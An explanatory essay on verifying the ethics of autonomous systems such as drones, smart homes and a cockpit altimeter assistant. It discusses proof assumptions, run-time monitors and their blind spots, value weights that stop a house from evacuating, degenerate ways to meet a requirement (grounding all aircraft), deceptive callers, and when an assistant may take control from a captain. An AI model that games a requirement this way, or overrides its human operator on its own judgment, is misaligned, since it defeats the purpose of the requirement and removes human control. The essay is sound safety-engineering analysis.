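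Simulation is useful for the first layer and model checking for the second, the rules layer. For the third, the principles layer, Fisher and colleagues recommend agents with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and cite the work on unmanned aircraft. When they wrote, they knew of no industrial-strength system even at the rules layer, and human pilots were their only example for the principles layer.

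One proposal for deciding what to verify is to start from the licence that a person would need for the same job. A pilot has to know the rules and which ones matter most. For example, if a drone is about to crash, its remote pilot should tell air traffic control and cross into a prohibited but unpopulated area rather than obey the boundary and crash into a town. It is harder to account for everything that examiners take for granted. No test checks whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off, but software won't treat this as a fault unless someone has provided for it. Examiners also largely assume that pilots don't want to crash, which was not true of the Germanwings co-pilot.

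A requirement also has to rule out useless ways of meeting it. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic controller could keep aircraft apart by grounding all of them. Similarly, an assistant could try to stop the captain from holding a false belief about her altitude by reading the altitude aloud every second. The requirement would have to limit how often the assistant may speak.

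### When the labels are wrong

The aircraft looking for a landing site relies on labels such as "empty field". Suppose its planner gives that label to a field where a family is picnicking behind a hedge. The aircraft will land there, and every property the model checker confirmed will still be true, because the aircraft believed it was choosing the least harmful site.

Newer work shares this limit. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same family of tools, which check the agent's actual code before it runs, without slowing it down. Its example property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, which holds even if the agent is lost and the belief is false.

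A guarantee can include the assumption it depends on. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes work on a "governor" that assesses a robot's options and keeps only the most ethical ones. In one example, the robot has to stop a person from falling into a hole. The three researchers proved that the person won't fall if the robot can find a safe path to them whenever it believes they are in danger. They also used a probabilistic model checker to calculate how likely a fall was. That figure is more useful to a regulator than an unconditional claim, although its accuracy depends on the probabilities used to calculate it.

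During operation, the best available remedy is run-time verification, in which a monitor checks data from the running system against a formal requirement. In the cockpit, a monitor could compare the altitude from satellite navigation with the height measured by radar and raise the alarm when the two don't fit the terrain map. But sensor data is noisy, and the monitor may share a fault with the system it watches. It also detects a violation only as it happens or afterwards. A monitor for "nobody is in the field" might not report a violation until the aircraft is 50 feet above people picnicking there. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider run-time verification unsuitable for critical safety properties, where even one violation is unacceptable.

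Monitoring the assumptions behind the proof is better, because an assumption can fail well before anyone gets hurt. If the proof assumes that the camera covers the whole field, the monitor should raise an alert as soon as a hedge blocks the view. Fisher and colleagues mention an attempt to detect failed assumptions this way, but say that its example is simpler than any real autonomous system.

### The house that would not evacuate

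Dennis and Fisher report a failure caused by the principles, although the labels were right. They were working on a smart home that judges its actions by the doctrine of double effect. If there is a fire at night, it should turn on the lights and tell people to leave. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10, and "the lights are on" a value of −1 because lights use electricity.

The house did not start the evacuation. People need light to leave, so the lights are a means to their safety. Because the lights have a negative value, the doctrine rules them out as a means, even though the good is ten times as large. In the paper's simplified model, switching on the lights also violates the clause against intending harm, because having them on is an intended effect.

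Some researchers argue that if the people affected approve the values and rules, the system is correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher use this case against that argument, because many people would have read the list of values and approved it. The designers also could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher are now inclined to treat electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the lights themselves would be harmless and the electricity use would be a side effect.

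A mistake in a ranking can be just as serious. In Dennis and colleagues' example of an unmanned aircraft that turns left to avoid people and a manned aircraft, the text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome (4) and damage to the unmanned aircraft as the least bad (1). The code printed beside it reverses these numbers. This is probably a slip in the article, since the aircraft it describes makes the right choice. But a program that applied the comparison rule above to the printed numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and it would still pass a check that tested only whether it followed its own ranking.

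Scenario checks can catch both mistakes. Dennis and Fisher's group tried to verify that the house always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night, and the faulty model can't pass that test. Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system adapting to its users' values could repeat standard scenarios after every change and flag any alarming result.

Other tools check the rules directly. In *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, Scandurra, De Sanctis and Filippone give a formal meaning to social, legal and ethical rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless...". A rule can include a time limit or a temporary suspension, and their tools find rules that conflict or repeat one another. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) applies fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to risk-based decisions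 in medicine. It converts the decision model into a Petri net, a kind of diagram of states and transitions that engineers can check formally.

Such tools would help the cockpit designer notice that "warn the captain below 2,500 feet" conflicts with "stay silent during landing". They can't find a duty that nobody wrote down, because a missing rule doesn't conflict with anything. When people disagree about whether the assistant may overrule a competent captain, a proof can show what each answer would lead to, but not which answer is right.

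### Running out of time

The agent in the unmanned aircraft only has to compare a few labelled plans, which takes almost no time. The slow part, model checking, happens before the flight. If a system instead searches for proofs during the flight, the search may not finish before the aircraft reaches the hill, or may never finish.

Stopping a proof search early is especially dangerous for Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of the doctrine of double effect, in which an action passes the first clause if the program *cannot* prove that it is forbidden. If the designer stops the search after five seconds, the program may not have found a proof that exists. Treating the unfinished search as if no proof existed would then permit a forbidden action.

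The designer should therefore count an unfinished search as a failed test and have the program take a default action. For the altimeter assistant, a sensible default is to warn the captain. The program needs only a clock to decide when to switch to the default, so a model checker can easily confirm that it always switches in time, provided the clock and the surrounding software work as modelled.

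A safe default is hard to find. A car can often slow down and stop, but an aircraft can't, and Flight 1549 lost height with every second of waiting. Once the warnings have failed, the altimeter assistant has no neutral option either. Leaving the captain in control could kill everybody if she is mistaken, and taking control could ruin a sound approach if she isn't. A designer who makes either one the default decides the ethical question in advance for every flight on which the program runs out of time.

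Designers can avoid some of these delays by using a simpler language for urgent decisions, with a few ranked concerns and no nested beliefs, and keeping the richer logic for decisions that can wait. The simpler language can't express some distinctions that may matter. According to Fisher and colleagues, more than 30 years of research have not removed the trade-off between symbolic reasoning and speed.

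### False statements

A machine that accepts statements from people can end up reasoning from false ones, as Briggs's deceived robot did. Suppose someone tells an unmanned aircraft that a field full of people is empty. Storing this as "the caller believes, or wants me to believe, that the field is empty" is much safer than storing it as a fact about the field. A designer can then require independent evidence before the aircraft acts on the claim, and a model checker can verify that the aircraft never treats a field as empty on one person's word.

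Requiring evidence for every statement would go too far, because the aircraft would also ignore an honest caller who could see children its camera had missed. One compromise is for the aircraft to accept unsupported claims that a danger exists, but not unsupported claims that a danger is absent. But then a malicious caller could report people in every field and force the aircraft onto a road.

The machine can also ask questions such as "How do you know the field is empty?", which may expose a careless mistake. A second caller may also contradict the first. But a prepared liar can answer such questions, and two callers may be working together. A proof about the program cannot establish that a person is telling the truth. At most, it can show how much harm one false statement could do.

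Actions can mislead a machine as well. The intruder that matched every turn drove the unmanned aircraft back to base without sending any message. If an opponent knows how an agent ranks its concerns, it can predict which plan the agent will try after each one fails. Dennis and colleagues also worried that revealing the whole policy may be undesirable, so they have the agent send the external planner the list of concerns but not the ranking.

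### Beliefs that change within seconds

Even a correct belief about the captain may soon become false. Suppose the assistant works out that she thinks she is at 3,000 feet. Three seconds later, she glances at the satellite display and realises her mistake. If the assistant then takes control, it acts on an outdated belief and may fight a captain who has just started to climb.

An assistant can keep track of the aircraft's altitude more easily than the captain's beliefs. An aircraft descending at 10 feet a second loses 30 feet in three seconds, and the assistant can correct for that. It can't calculate what the captain has noticed in the same way, because a single glance can reverse what she believes.

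A designer can timestamp every belief, as DCEC does, and add an expiry time. After five seconds, say, "the captain thinks she is above the minimum" would become "the assistant doesn't know what the captain thinks", unless there was new evidence. A model checker could verify that the assistant never takes control based on an expired belief. But the designer has to guess the right expiry time, and the assistant will act on old information if it is too long or never know enough to act if it is too short.

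Asking the captain again just before taking control gives the assistant the most recent information. "Do you know we're at 2,000 feet?" takes only a couple of seconds to say, but the captain has to understand it and reply while she is flying. When there is no time for that, the decision should depend on the height of the ground and the rate of descent, which the assistant can measure.

Handing control to a person can also be dangerous. Fisher and colleagues point out that people need time to understand the situation before they can make reasonable decisions. If the captain needs 15 seconds to do that and another 10 to stop the descent, a handover 20 seconds before impact will end in a crash even if no one makes a mistake. The assistant should therefore climb to a safe height before returning the controls.

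Before it does, it needs to know that the captain now has the right altitude in mind. It could ask her to repeat the figure, but a correct answer would show only that she had heard it. She might say "2,600 feet" while still trusting an altimeter that shows 3,600. It could test this better by asking her to reset the pressure to 29.90 and then checking the setting and the reading on the dial.
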